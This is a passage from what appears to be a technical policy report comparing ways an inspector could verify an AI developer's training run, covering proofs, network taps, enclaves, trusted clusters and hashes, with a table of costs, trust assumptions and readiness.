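A valid proof shows that the committed numbers satisfy the declared equations, but not which chips did the computation or when. A developer could invent a small, lawful run, prove every step of it, and use its main data centre for something else. The taps in the June 2026 design address this by tying the proofs to traffic recorded by the inspector's equipment. The taps don't capture traffic inside a server, though, and the inspector must still confirm that every cable has one.

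Like replay, proofs can't reveal undeclared runs elsewhere, and they don't replace the rules on starting weights and data order.

The table compares five ways to check the example run. The developer can combine them, for instance by committing to hashes now and opening the files in a trusted cluster later.

| Arrangement | What the inspector sees | What it proves | Whom each side must trust | Cost | Readiness |
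|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files handed over | Complete checkpoints, data and code for the drawn segments | The drawn segments replay correctly | The developer trusts the inspector to keep the files safe; the inspector trusts its own machines | 154,000 chip-days for 59 of 1,000 segments, plus storage | Works on small models; nobody has shown it at frontier scale |
| Trusted cluster | Hashes and a verdict | The same | Both trust the vetted chips, or the walls and guards around them | The same computing, plus a secure site; three times the computing with three separate clusters | Designs and early pilots |
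| Enclave | Hashes and a signed verdict | The drawn blocks replay correctly | Both trust the chip maker; the inspector also trusts that nobody has broken into the chip | 11–36% extra training time in tests, and slow checks | Works for fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion weights; doubtful against states |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hashes, proofs and the model's rough size | The proved steps follow the committed procedure | Both trust the cryptography and the public checking program; the inspector also needs evidence from the hardware | About 1,000 times the cost of each fine-tuning step in tests; 2–10% of the training budget in the June 2026 projection | Works for limited fine-tuning of models of up to 13 billion weights; frontier version projected for about 2029 |
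| Hashes alone | Hashes | The files have not changed since the developer committed to them | The inspector trusts the developer's account of the training | Minutes of hashing per checkpoint, plus storage | Ready now |
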